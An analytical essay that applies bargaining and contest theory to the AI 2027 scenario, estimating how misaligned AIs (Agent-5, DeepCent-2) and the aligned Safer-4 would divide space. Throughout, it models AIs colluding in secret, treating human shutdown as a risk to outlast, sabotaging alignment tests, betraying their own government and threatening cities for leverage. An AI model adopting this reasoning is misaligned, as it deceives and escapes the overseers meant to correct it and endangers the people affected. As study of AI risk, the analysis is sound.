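Such delays matter little to Agent-5, because they put only a tiny part of space out of its reach. As a rough estimate, suppose the spoils are a ball of space with a radius of fifty million light years, and each year of delay shortens that radius by one light year. A ten-year delay then loses about six ten-millionths of the total. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is a larger expected loss, so Agent-5 should be willing to wait ten years to avoid it.

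So the only large drawback of war for a misaligned AI is the chance of permanent loss. Even if it didn't lose to its rival, a nuclear war might wreck the human economy while the robot factories still depend on it for supplies, as they do in 2028. Humans might also find out what the AIs are doing. In the race ending, two AIs at war would have trouble keeping their shared secret, and people might shut both down.

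The danger of a shutdown shrinks quickly, however. According to AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Some risk may remain when the two AIs make their pact in 2028, but little should be left by the 2029 deal. Fear of a shutdown is therefore a weaker reason for an equal split in the race ending.

In the slowdown ending, exposure would hurt only DeepCent-2, since the White House already knows about the secret talks and Beijing doesn't.

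| Possible result of a war | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 (race ending) | Safer-4 (slowdown ending) | DeepCent-2 (slowdown ending) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of chips and factories | A delay of a few years, which costs almost nothing | A delay, which may matter more to its human overseers | A delay |
| Nuclear or biological attack | Serious only if it ends their ability to rebuild | Kills the people Safer-4 serves | Serious only if it ends its ability to rebuild |
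| Humans discover the AIs' plans | Possible shutdown of both, though less likely each month | Little to lose | Beijing may shut it down |

### How can the weaker AI hurt the stronger one without winning?

Culp argues that even a much less capable AI could do catastrophic harm to its rival. DeepCent's AI might get China to threaten American labs or bomb datacenters, or it might persuade the world to shut down both AIs. His intuitive estimate is a 69.9% chance that this influence would be enough for the two to prefer a contract to competing, if negotiating took no time or resources.

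In the bargaining model, an AI that can't win a war still gets a share if it might bring down both sides. Suppose DeepCent-2 has no chance of winning but a 20% chance of bringing down both AIs if the talks fail. Without a deal, the American AI can expect 80% of the spoils and DeepCent-2 nothing. Nash's formula divides the remaining 20% equally, so the American AI gets 90% and DeepCent-2 gets 10%. If war is only an outside option, the American AI gets just the 80% it could expect from fighting, and DeepCent-2 gets the full 20%.

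It is less clear that DeepCent-2 could use these levers. The slowdown ending shows how an accusation might go. In June 2028, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can see its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed, but DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it sabotaged them. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, lie detectors wouldn't settle the matter either, because China would distrust American ones and its own AIs could tamper with Chinese ones.

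A Chinese AI that accused Agent-5 would probably meet the same suspicion in Washington. The accusation would also give Beijing a reason to look more closely at its own AI. So the threat of alerting the humans seems to give the Chinese AI less leverage than Culp suggests, especially once officials on both sides depend on their AIs for advice.

Persuading Beijing to attack American datacenters is more plausible. In the race ending, the Chinese AIs are already telling their military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. But the Americans would strike back, and because about 60% of China's compute is at a single site by August 2027, DeepCent-2 might lose more from the exchange than Agent-5 would.

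A threat to stop cooperating is easier to believe, because carrying it out would do DeepCent-2 much less harm. In both endings, the AIs have to design Consensus-1 together, and each has to get its own country to replace its chips. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 also benefits from DeepCent-2's help against the Chinese government. DeepCent-2 can withhold all this by doing nothing. Safer-4 or Agent-5 would then have to get by force what it could have gotten by leaving DeepCent-2 a share.

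### What does patience do for each side?

Agent-5's patience helps it bargain, because it can turn down a poor offer and wait for a better one. But it also has no reason to fight just to settle sooner, so DeepCent-2 need not fear an attack out of impatience.

In Rubinstein's model, bargaining power depends on how much each side loses from a delay compared with the other. The loss of distant stars is so small that almost any other risk would outweigh it. On the rough estimate above, a month's delay reduces the spoils by about five billionths. A 0.1% monthly risk that humans discover an AI's plans and stop it would give that AI an expected loss 200,000 times as large. Bargaining power would then depend mostly on which AI is in more danger while the talks continue.

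In the race ending, DeepCent-2 is probably the AI at greater risk of being shut down. In late 2027, Chinese safety researchers present a case that it is misaligned, which frightens the General Secretary, while the American Oversight Committee is "jubilant" about Agent-5. By mid-2028, American authorities accept nearly everything Agent-5 recommends. If DeepCent-2's monthly risk were twice Agent-5's, Rubinstein's bargaining rule would give Agent-5 two thirds of the spoils. Agent-5 might get more, because it would have no rival left if Beijing shut DeepCent-2 down.

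The slowdown ending could be different, because Safer-4 answers to people with shorter time horizons. In March 2028 the Vice President is far behind in the polls. The treaty comes in July, and by September he has a five-point lead before the November election. Some of Safer-4's overseers therefore have a reason to want a deal soon. But DeepCent-2 also has reason to hurry, since OpenBrain's lead is growing and DeepCent-2 may have little left to bargain with if it falls far enough behind.

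### Safer-4 has people to protect

Agent-5 wouldn't mind a war that killed a hundred million Americans as long as it kept its ability to rebuild, whereas Safer-4 would because its overseers would. In the model, this concern increases the American side's loss from war, and Nash's formula lowers its share by half of the increase.

In the example with a 90% win probability and 30% destruction, Nash's formula gives a 78/22 split. If Safer-4's overseers would give up a further 20% of the spoils to prevent the deaths a war would cause, Safer-4's war payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.43. The split becomes 68/32, so DeepCent-2 gains ten points without becoming any stronger.

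The split departs from 78/22 partly because DeepCent-2 betrays its own side. If Beijing were bargaining for itself and cared as much about Chinese deaths as the Americans did about theirs, the two sides' concern for their own people would cancel out, and the split would return to 78/22. DeepCent-2 sees the Chinese population as an obstacle, so it can bargain as if those deaths didn't matter.

The extra 20% is a guess and could be far too low. Because they will never see the distant universe, many people would give up most of it to prevent a nuclear war. If Safer-4's overseers cared that much, its war payoff could drop below DeepCent-2's. Nash's formula would then give Safer-4 less than half of the spoils despite its 90% chance of winning. Under that formula, Safer-4 gets "most" of space only if the American side expects more from a war than DeepCent-2 does, even after counting the dead.

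AI 2027 contains some evidence that the overseers' fear of war was modest. The President chose to race for outright victory rather than take the compromise with China that Safer-3 had also offered him. He reasoned that China might not fight and that a deal could probably stop a war before it went nuclear. A leader who takes that gamble puts less pressure on his AI to concede. Still, the risks he takes in a race may differ from those he would accept in an actual war.

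### Could DeepCent-2 get more by threatening people?

So far, each side's war payoff has been fixed. But DeepCent-2 can choose how to fight, and it might threaten to fight in a way that is worse for both sides if the threat gets it a better deal. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining solution to cover threats. Each side first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the sides then bargain from there. Each side therefore picks its threat for its effect on the deal, even if carrying it out would be a poor way to fight.

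When both sides value shares equally, the American AI's share is one half plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. In the example, it is 0.5 + (0.63 − 0.07)/2 = 0.78. The American side wants to widen this difference and the Chinese side wants to narrow it, so a threat helps the side that makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself.

Suppose DeepCent-2 threatens to attack American cities as well as military targets. If it did so, Safer-4's side would lose additional value equal to 30% of the spoils, and DeepCent-2 would lose an additional 5% through retaliation. The disagreement payoffs become 0.33 for Safer-4 and 0.02 for DeepCent-2, so Safer-4's share falls to 65.5% and DeepCent-2's rises from 22% to 34.5%. Safer-4 is easier to threaten than Agent-5 here because it is aligned and cares about people. The same threat would gain DeepCent-2 nothing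 against Agent-5 if it did no more damage to Agent-5's machines than to DeepCent-2's own.

Safer-4 could also threaten to destroy every Chinese datacenter if the talks fail. But DeepCent-2's war payoff is only 0.07, so even if carrying out the threat would wipe out that payoff without hurting Safer-4, the threat would add just 3.5 points to Safer-4's share. Threats like this work better against the stronger side because it has more to lose.

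In AI 2027, DeepCent-2 asks what Safer-4 will offer and makes no threats. There are two good reasons why it might not try them.

DeepCent-2 may not be able to make its threat to attack the cities believable. In Nash's model each side is bound to carry out its threat. But once the talks have failed, an attack would lower DeepCent-2's own payoff from 0.07 to 0.02, so it would rather not attack, and Safer-4 knows this. Abreu and Pearce find in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcement is much less of a problem when two parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. A threat can then be something a side does while it waits for an agreement. The American cyberattacks on DeepCent are an example, because the United States would want to continue them even if they had no effect on the talks.

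The other reason is that Safer-4 would have a strong incentive not to reward threats. If threatening cities gains DeepCent-2 12.5 points, it has an incentive to look for a worse threat, and so does anyone who bargains with Safer-4 later. Safer-4 could adopt a policy of offering the same 78/22 split whether or not DeepCent-2 threatens the cities. If DeepCent-2 knows this in advance, it gains nothing from the threat and would only lose the extra 5% by carrying it out.

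Refusing to give in to threats works only if DeepCent-2 believes Safer-4 will refuse before it commits itself to an attack. If it has already built a system that will attack automatically, refusing would kill the people Safer-4 is trying to protect. Safer-4 also has to decide what counts as a threat. An attack on missile silos would be part of any serious war, so the damage belongs in the estimate of what each side would expect from a war. An attack on cities that DeepCent-2 would consider only as a way to gain concessions is a threat. Many attacks would fall between the two, and DeepCent-2 would have reason to disguise its threats as ordinary military plans.

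Threats can even leave one side worse off than if there were no bargaining and each side did what was best for itself. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that this can happen under Nash's solution when it starts from the sides' chosen threats. (The paper is about cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate, but the result applies to bargaining in general.) In the example, if Safer-4's side lost 40% from the threat instead of 30%, Safer-4 would end up with 60.5%, less than the 63% it would expect from an ordinary war. Treutlein points to recent work on threat-resistant bargaining, which uses rules for dividing gains that don't give a side more for making threats, but does not settle which rule the sides should use.

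Threats also help explain why the Chinese government is left out of the deal. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes how the economists Kohlberg and Neyman extended Nash's approach to any number of players. One of their conditions is that a player whose actions have no effect on anyone's payoff gets nothing. The Chinese government is close to that position by July 2028, because DeepCent-2 controls much of what the government would need to resist.

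### When a bigger share matters less

All the splits so far assume that each AI values every extra galaxy equally. An AI that values the first galaxy more than the thousandth would prefer a small guaranteed share to a chance of everything, and it would give up more to avoid a war.

Under Culp's odds, Nash's formula gives 65/35. If DeepCent-2's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, a quarter of the spoils is half as good to it as all of them. A 10% chance of everything is then worth 0.1 to it, the same as a certain 1%, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. It would therefore accept just over 1%, whereas an AI that valued every star equally would insist on more than 10%.

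DeepCent-2's bargained share falls too. If that share is y, Agent-5 gains 0.6 − y and DeepCent-2 gains √y − 0.1. The product of these gains is largest when y is about 0.23, which gives a 77/23 split. If only Agent-5 has diminishing gains, the split becomes 49/51, so Agent-5 gets slightly less than half despite being four times as likely to win. If both have diminishing gains of this kind, the split is 63/37, close to the original. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) presents a model in which the player who dislikes risk more also ends up with less.

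Agent-5 would be just as cautious if it valued every star equally, since it loses so little by waiting, so its caution doesn't show that its gains diminish as it acquires more. Its drive to accumulate resources suggests that they diminish slowly, if at all, and the same goes for DeepCent-2.

Safer-4 is a better candidate, because the people it serves are "as yet not ambitious enough" to want the colonies it plans for them. If they care mainly about a safe Earth and a few nearby stars, a small part of the spoils would give them most of what they want. That would lower Safer-4's share for the same reason that it lowers DeepCent-2's in the calculation above. If Safer-4 also had to count the deaths a war would cause, its share would be lower still.

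## Does the split follow capability?

Any estimate of the American AI's chance of winning a war in *AI 2027* depends on which of the scenario's figures for chips, research speed and months of delay we use to measure strength, and on how much we assume a given advantage helps. Reasonable choices put the estimate anywhere from 50% to 98%.

### What "more powerful" could mean

Compute is the obvious measure of capability, because chips limit how many copies of an AI a side can run. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 work at 75 times human speed. OpenBrain has about five times DeepCent's compute, so if both companies' models were equally efficient, DeepCent could run about 80,000 copies of its own model at that speed.

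A war would change that ratio, though. About 60% of China's compute sits at one site, and if an American strike destroyed it, 5 to 1 would become 12.5 to 1. China could lower the ratio by cutting off America's supply of chips from Taiwan. *AI 2027* has the world's stock of AI chips doubling about once a year, so if OpenBrain lost 80% of a year's new chips and China lost none, the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1.

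Research speed gives a much smaller American advantage. OpenBrain's progress multiplier of 200x and DeepCent's of 150x are in a ratio of 4 to 3, or 20 to 9 if the 150x doesn't yet include the 40% slowdown from American cyberattacks. The resulting gap might later close, because *AI 2027* assumes that better algorithms eventually run into hard limits. If ordinary human research would need ten years to reach those limits, OpenBrain would get there in 18 days and DeepCent in 24, starting from the same point. After that, the number of chips would be the main difference between them.

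A lead in months is harder to interpret because its effect on relative strength depends on how fast strength grows. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind in November 2027. If each side's strength doubles every year, as the robot economy does, a three-month lead makes the leader only 1.2 times as strong. If strength doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 8 times as strong.

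DeepCent's delay can shrink even while its gap in algorithmic progress grows. In mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind and OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5x, so DeepCent is missing about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In August 2027 it is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier has reached 25x, so the gap could be up to 50 months of ordinary progress, or somewhat less because the multiplier was still rising during those two months.

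The ability to destroy hardly depends on computing power or the size of an army. A country with a tenth of the world's chips can still have nuclear weapons, and a single engineered microbe could do as much damage as an army. If both sides can ruin each other, they are equal by this measure. But this ability doesn't improve either side's odds of winning, so it belongs in the bargaining model as a cost of war.

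### From a ratio of strengths to the odds of winning

Economists turn strengths into odds with a contest success function, a formula that takes what each side commits to a fight and gives each side's chance of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who was studying rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to capture a prize instead of producing something. If the American side has strength A and the Chinese side has strength C, the American win probability is

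p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Cᵐ)

The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage is. With a 5 to 1 advantage in compute and an exponent of 1, the American side wins 5 times out of 6, or 83%. An exponent of 2 squares both strengths and raises its chance of winning to 25 out of 26, or 96%. An exponent of 0.5 takes their square roots and lowers it to 69%. If strength is measured by the 4 to 3 ratio of research speeds instead, an exponent of 1 gives only 57%.

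*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding" and exponents below 1 "poor-rewarding". At the rich-rewarding extreme, the larger side always wins. The same rule decides each battlefield in Colonel Blotto, a classic game in which two players spread their forces over several battlefields. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) compares this rule with Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1, which it describes as well suited to cybersecurity investment, where a side that spends less still gets something.

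*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) applies the same kind of formula to two groups that negotiate under the threat of conflict, unsure of their relative strength. It also lists uses of such formulas in research on advertising, sports and tournaments, and cites an overview by the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas.

Nobody has measured the exponent for a war between superintelligences. The American officials in *AI 2027* who wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless are in effect worrying that it is high. The cyberwar in the slowdown ending suggests a lower one. The two sides are deadlocked when OpenBrain has five times the compute, and even two months later American attacks slow DeepCent by less than half. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite an older theoretical paper that they read as predicting that AI progress will eventually favor cyberdefense. But a war would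 not be fought only in cyberspace, and an advantage may matter more with drones and missiles.

The formula is also open to question. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that in Tullock's version a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He proposed making the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of their ratio. He argued that ratios suit an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and the weapons stay effective, while differences fit better when the loser has sanctuaries, information is poor, or the winner gets tired and distracted.

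If both sides in an arms race double their forces, Tullock's formula leaves the odds unchanged, while Hirshleifer's alternative improves the stronger side's odds because the gap in strength has doubled. If one unit of strength is 1% of the world's 2027 compute, OpenBrain has 50 and DeepCent has 10. With k = 0.04, a value Hirshleifer used in his examples, OpenBrain's win probability is again 83%. If both sides then double their strength, it rises to 96%. In the race ending, both countries have built enormous arsenals by 2029, and under Hirshleifer's formula that buildup alone would have favoured the Americans.

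Hirshleifer's alternative also gives the weaker side something even if it doesn't fight. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that wants it more commits about 66 units of effort, and the other side's best choice is to commit none, yet it still ends up with 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer reasoned that a victor has to find and extract the spoils, which takes effort even when nobody resists. Space might be an extreme case, because an AI that had launched a few probes before losing a war on Earth could be very hard to chase down. If so, DeepCent-2's war payoff would be higher than we would expect from its chance of winning.

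### What the odds are worth in a deal

Hirshleifer notes that a contest formula can give either a chance of winning everything or a share of the prize. If it gives a share, an advantage of 5 to 1 produces an 83/17 split, the proportional split. But that is the result of a fight, and a deal that avoids a fight also has a surplus to divide.

The next table uses Nash's solution, under which the American share of the spoils is p × (1 − d) + d/2. Here p is the probability that America would win a war, and d is the fraction of the spoils the war would destroy, set at 30%. The strengths come from the story, but the growth rates, the exponents and the 30% are assumptions. Each cell gives p and then the American share.

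| Measure of strength | American advantage | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal ability to destroy, treated as strength | 1 to 1 | 50%, share 50% | 50%, share 50% | 50%, share 50% |
| Three-month lead, strength doubles every year | 1.2 to 1 | 52%, share 52% | 54%, share 53% | 59%, share 56% |
| Research speed, cyberattacks already included | 4 to 3 | 54%, share 53% | 57%, share 55% | 64%, share 60% |
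| OpenBrain's compute before the merger of the American projects | 2 to 1 | 59%, share 56% | 67%, share 62% | 80%, share 71% |
| Research speed, cyberattacks not yet included | 20 to 9 | 60%, share 57% | 69%, share 63% | 83%, share 73% |
| OpenBrain's compute after the merger | 5 to 1 | 69%, share 63% | 83%, share 73% | 96%, share 82% |
| Three-month lead, strength doubles every month | 8 to 1 | 74%, share 67% | 89%, share 77% | 98%, share 84% |

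The share rises with strength in every column, but more slowly than win probability. With d at 30%, each extra point of win probability adds 0.7 points to the share, which can't exceed 85% because half of what a war would destroy always goes to the weaker side.

This limit matters most for the race ending, where Agent-5 may be far ahead in quality. If its algorithms got 100 times as much out of each chip as DeepCent-2's did, then with twice the chips its advantage would be 200 to 1. At an exponent of 1, Agent-5 would win 99.5% of the wars that have a winner, and its share would be just under 85%, compared with 62% for chips alone. Under Nash's formula, it could get 99% only if a war would destroy no more than 2% of the spoils.

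If war is only an outside option and both AIs are equally patient, a small advantage gains the stronger AI nothing. If war would destroy 30% of the spoils, the American AI gets more than half only if its win probability is above 71%, which requires an advantage of more than 2.5 to 1 at an exponent of 1. The 4 to 3 advantage in research speed therefore gives a 50/50 split at all three exponents. The 5 to 1 advantage in compute gives 50/50 at an exponent of 0.5, 58/42 at 1 and 67/33 at 2.

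These results depend on figures that *AI 2027* forecast for the two countries in April 2025. A different compute share for China would change them only modestly. At an exponent of 1 and with OpenBrain still at 50%, doubling China's share from 10% to 20% of the world total would lower the American share of the spoils from 73% to 65%. Halving it to 5% would raise the American share to 79%. Estimates of how many months China's models lag need more care, since they depend on what one compares, and release dates can make a lag look shorter than it is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something comparable to R1 before o1 came out.

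### When the poorer side fights harder

The calculations above count everything a side has as its strength in a war. But a side can choose what share of its resources to put into fighting, and the poorer side often puts in a larger share. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that this is why poorer or smaller contenders often gain on richer ones rather than falling further behind. He also used it to explain why governments often redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

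The online write-up *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out equations in which each side divides its resources between production and fighting. What both sides produce goes into a common pool, which Tullock's formula divides according to how much each side spent on fighting.

Suppose one side has 5 units of resources and the other has 1, the exponent is 1, and the two sides' production adds up. The poorer side does best by putting its whole unit into fighting, because anything it produced would go into a pool that the richer side mostly fills, while more fighting wins it a bigger share of that pool. The richer side puts only about 1.45 of its 5 units into fighting, because beyond that point the loss from a smaller pool would outweigh the gain from a larger share. It ends up with 59% of the pool, though it started with 83% of the resources. If the richer side had at most three times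 the poorer side's resources, both would spend the same amount on fighting and split the pool evenly.

The paradox fails when fighting is decisive enough. In the same example, the richer side gets 74% of the pool at an exponent of 2 and 83% at an exponent of 3, which matches its share of the resources. Its share of the pool begins to exceed its share of the resources at exponents just above 3, and is 88% at 4. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested predictions of the model in laboratory experiments, and later papers on contests cite their results as support for the paradox.

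Something similar happens in *AI 2027*. In August 2027, China has a seventh of America's compute, but it has concentrated its chips in one project, so DeepCent has half as much as OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, America, the richer side, stops holding back when the race seems close and merges its projects, which concentrates its chips too.

The paradox probably would not last until the AIs bargain. In Hirshleifer's model, the richer side holds back because fighting reduces the production that the two sides are fighting over. The spoils in *AI 2027* are mostly in space and already exist. Agent-5 could spend several years building nothing but weapons and lose only a tiny part of the spoils. DeepCent-2 could do the same, so both would commit everything they have, and the stronger side's odds would return to 83% for a 5 to 1 advantage at an exponent of 1. Safer-4 might hold back somewhat more,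 since its overseers face voters who want jobs, medicine and cheap goods.

An early advantage may also lead to a larger one. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models power as an asset that players accumulate and that raises their chance of winning later conflicts over resources. The AI race works partly like this, because a better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. Hirshleifer's paradox describes how much each side fights with the resources it has now, so the richer side could still use its winnings to get further ahead.

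### Weapons that survive a first strike

A second-strike capability is a force that can survive a surprise attack and still do terrible damage. Missile submarines are the usual example, since an attacker can't easily find them all. A country with such a force can keep a stronger country from winning a war, even if it has no real chance of winning itself.

In the bargaining model, a Chinese second strike raises the chance that a war leaves no winner. If that chance is 80%, and the odds of winning the remaining wars equal the compute ratio (an exponent of 1), Nash's formula gives the American side 57% of the spoils with a 5 to 1 lead in compute and 60% with a 100 to 1 lead. Twenty times as many chips add only three points because compute affects the outcome only in the one war in five that somebody wins. If war is just an outside option and both AIs are equally patient, the split is 50/50 at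 both ratios.

This makes the submarine-hunting drones on Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of possible American weapons more important than they look. If the drones worked and cut the chance of a war without a winner from 80% to 10%, the American share with a 5 to 1 advantage in compute would rise from 57% to 80%, without any extra chips. Designing the drones would take a very capable AI, so capability can affect the split by making a war less mutually destructive, which the ratio of chips doesn't capture.

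A second strike also has to threaten something that the other AI values. Safer-4 would care about attacks on American cities, while Agent-5 would care only about losing its ability to rebuild. That ability would be hard to destroy because OpenBrain's datacenters are on campuses across the United States. So China's nuclear weapons probably help DeepCent-2 more in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, as long as DeepCent-2 can credibly threaten to get China to use them.

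The slowdown ending has some of this logic. In a footnote to the December 2027 chapter, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a report arguing that the dynamics of mutual nuclear destruction also apply to advanced AI to some extent. But when the AIs make their deal seven months later, the only reason given for the division is that Safer-4's side is more powerful. If China could still destroy the United States then, the American side's greater power should have mattered less.

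### Could the two endings confirm a rule?

Safer-4 gets "most" of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets "the rest". Outside the top row of the table, the American share runs from 52% to 84%, which always counts as "most", as do the proportional splits that the same odds would give. The wording rules out only the results in which both sides get half, as happens when they have an equal ability to destroy, or when one has a small advantage under the outside option principle. The slowdown ending therefore supports the weak claim that the stronger side gets more, but it can't confirm that shares are proportional to strength.

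An exact percentage alone wouldn't have shown which rule the AIs used either. Suppose the deal had been 75/25. A proportional split gives that result if the American AI has a 75% chance of winning, which at an exponent of 1 means a 3-to-1 advantage. Nash's formula with 30% destruction gives the same result at a win probability of about 86%, or a 6-to-1 advantage at the same exponent.

To make the rule testable, the scenario would have needed to include at least a win probability and the chance that a war leaves no winner, along with the percentage. It would also have needed to specify what happens if the talks fail and whether each AI values a second galaxy as much as the first.

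Even then, one deal could fit several rules by chance. Two deals made at different strengths would show more, for example if Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 had also worked out a split in December 2027, when the two sides' AIs were about equally capable. Comparing the deals would show how many percentage points of the spoils an increase in strength brought. The "extra few percent" that DeepCent-2 wants for letting China's government fall is compensation for a concession on Earth, and neither side's military strength changes, so it doesn't provide a second data point.

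The race ending gives neither a share nor a measure of strength in 2029, so it offers nothing to test.

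## What difference does it make that the two AIs want different things?

The calculations so far assume that both AIs value the spoils in the same way, so every gain for one is a loss for the other. That fits the race ending fairly well but not the slowdown ending, where both sides want space but only the American side cares much about the Earth. When two sides have different priorities, each can trade what it values less for what it values more, and both can end up with more than their strength alone would get them.

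*Moral Trade*, a philosophy article, gives the example of Victoria, who cares about animals far more than about poverty, and Paul, who cares about poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, which she wouldn't do for that cause alone. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor, without either of them changing their moral views. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the same idea to power struggles between agents with different values, which is closer to the position of the two AIs.

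### Earth in exchange for space

Suppose again that war is worth 0.4 to the American side and 0.1 to DeepCent-2, where 1 means getting everything a side wants. DeepCent-2 cares only about space, so its satisfaction equals its share of space. The American side puts a fraction e of all value on the Earth and the rest on space. Any efficient deal gives the American side the whole Earth, because DeepCent-2 loses nothing by giving it up. The two sides then only have to settle s, the American share of space.

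The American side's satisfaction is then e + (1 − e)s, and DeepCent-2's is 1 − s. Nash's solution picks the s that maximises the product of their gains over war:

(e + (1 − e)s − 0.4) × (0.9 − s)

If the American side puts half of all value on the Earth, this becomes (0.1 + 0.5s) × (0.9 − s), which peaks at s = 0.35. So the American side gets the Earth and 35% of space, and DeepCent-2 gets the other 65% of space, though it is only a quarter as likely to win a war. Both do better than if the American side got 65% of both the Earth and space. The American side's satisfaction rises from 0.65 to 0.675, and DeepCent-2's from 0.35 to 0.65.

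If the American side puts only 5% of all value on the Earth, it gets the Earth and about 63% of space. The next table shows other invented weights. The last column applies the outside option principle and assumes both sides are equally patient, in which case neither side's threat of war affects the deal at these odds.

| Weight on the Earth | American share of space (Nash) | American satisfaction (Nash) | DeepCent-2's satisfaction (Nash) | American share of space (equal patience) |
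| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 5% | 63% | 0.653 | 0.366 | 47% |
| 20% | 57.5% | 0.66 | 0.425 | 37.5% |
| 33% | 50% | 0.667 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50% | 35% | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0% |

The American side gives up so much space for the Earth, even though DeepCent-2 doesn't want the planet, because DeepCent-2 can refuse the whole deal, and a war would put the Earth at stake along with everything else. The more the American side cares about the Earth, the more it has to lose if the talks fail. If the Earth is half of all value to the American side, getting the Earth alone is worth 0.5, more than the 0.4 it expects from war. DeepCent-2 could then ask for all of space and still leave the American side better off than fighting.

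DeepCent-2 gets most of the benefit of the trade because it cares more about space. At a weight of 50%, the American side loses half as much satisfaction from each point of space it gives up as DeepCent-2 gains, so Nash's formula gives DeepCent-2 more space. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule matched Nash's in the earlier example, but here it gives the American side about 40% of space instead of the 35% it gets under Nash's. The rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and DeepCent-2's largest gain is limited because it can't get more than 100% of space.

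### What "most of the resources in space" assumes

With these odds, Nash's solution gives the American side more than half of space only if that side puts less than a third of all value on the Earth. In the other running example, with a 90% chance of winning and 30% destruction, the limit is about 60%. So whether Safer-4 gets "most" of space depends on its side's values as well as its strength.

A third is not a strict limit in one sense. The Earth's resources are almost nothing compared with those of space, so someone who valued resources purely by amount would give the Earth a weight near zero. Most people would give it far more, and many would probably put it above a third, since it contains everyone they know.

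The calculation also assumes that the American side values the last galaxy as much as the first. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundant resources could reduce conflict, argues that a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase adds the same value, often suits very large quantities better. If space held 10¹⁵ stars (a round number for illustration), 1% of it would be 10¹³ stars and would provide 13/15, or 87%, of the value on this scale. A side with those preferences would gain little from getting most of space instead of 1%.

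The slowdown deal therefore makes sense only if Safer-4 values distant resources nearly in proportion to their amount. Its overseers don't want that much yet, so Safer-4 is bargaining for what it predicts they will want later. If the prediction is wrong, Safer-4 has negotiated for galaxies when its overseers would have preferred something else.

The two sides can also trade nearby resources for distant ones. In *AI 2027*, people are settling the solar system soon after 2030, and colonists who want to see their new homes care about nearby places. An AI that hardly minds waiting can take the distant ones. The website's short summary, in which the Chinese AI gets resources deep in space, fits this pattern. DeepCent-2 would also lose little by giving up the near region. The scenario puts the edge of the galaxy 25,000 light years away, and a sphere with that radius has one eight-billionth the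 volume of a sphere with a radius of 50 million light years.

### The price of China

DeepCent-2 asks for "an extra few percent of resources" to let China's government fall. It loses almost nothing by consenting, so it should accept almost any extra share. Safer-4 should give up no more than a friendly government in Beijing is worth to its side. Any share between those limits leaves both better off.

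Suppose the American side puts 20% of all value on the Earth and 80% on space, and a fifth of the Earth's share, or 4% of all value, depends on replacing the Chinese government. The American side would then give up at most 5 percentage points of space (4% divided by 80%) for DeepCent-2's consent to the replacement. Nash's solution gives the American side 60% of space without that consent and 57.5% with it, so the American side gives up 2.5 points, half its maximum.

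That would count as "a few percent" if the phrase means percentage points of all space. If a side puts 5% of its weight on the Earth, and a fifth of the Earth's value still depends on China, it would give up at most about 1 point of space, and about half a point in the Nash bargain. At a weight of 50%, those figures are 20 and 10 points. So giving up "a few percent" fits a side that cares about the Earth a good deal, but not overwhelmingly. This is only weak evidence, because the share of the Earth's value that depends on China is a guess.

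DeepCent-2 accepts little mainly because it has no attachment to what it is giving up. According to the scenario, it would sell out the Chinese population "for a song". Safer-4 might also be able to bring down the Chinese government without DeepCent-2's help. If it had a 50% chance of doing so without losing anything, DeepCent-2's consent would be worth half as much, and its share under the Nash bargain would fall to 1.25 points.

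DeepCent-2 also has no one else to bargain with. Beijing would surely make concessions to stay in power, but it doesn't know that its own AI has offered to betray it, and it has little to give an AI that already runs its datacenters' security and advises its leaders.

Timing also matters, because in July 2028 the Chinese state still provides the chips and weapons that make DeepCent-2 worth bargaining with. DeepCent-2 would lose much of its leverage in an immediate coup. The government falls around 2030, when Consensus-1 can enforce the treaty and DeepCent-2 no longer needs Beijing. DeepCent-2 therefore gives up little by consenting to the government's fall, provided that Safer-4 can't act early.

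An AI that really represented the Chinese government would ask for far more. If the government valued its own rule as much as all of space, it would need all of space as compensation for losing power. The American side would offer at most 5 points, so there would be no deal. The deal is possible only because the Chinese AI doesn't bear the government's loss.

The people who lose from the deal don't take part in negotiating it. The Chinese government loses power. The American side gives up space that future colonists would otherwise have had, though the White House at least hears about the real deal. Ordinary Chinese people have no say and get none of that space.

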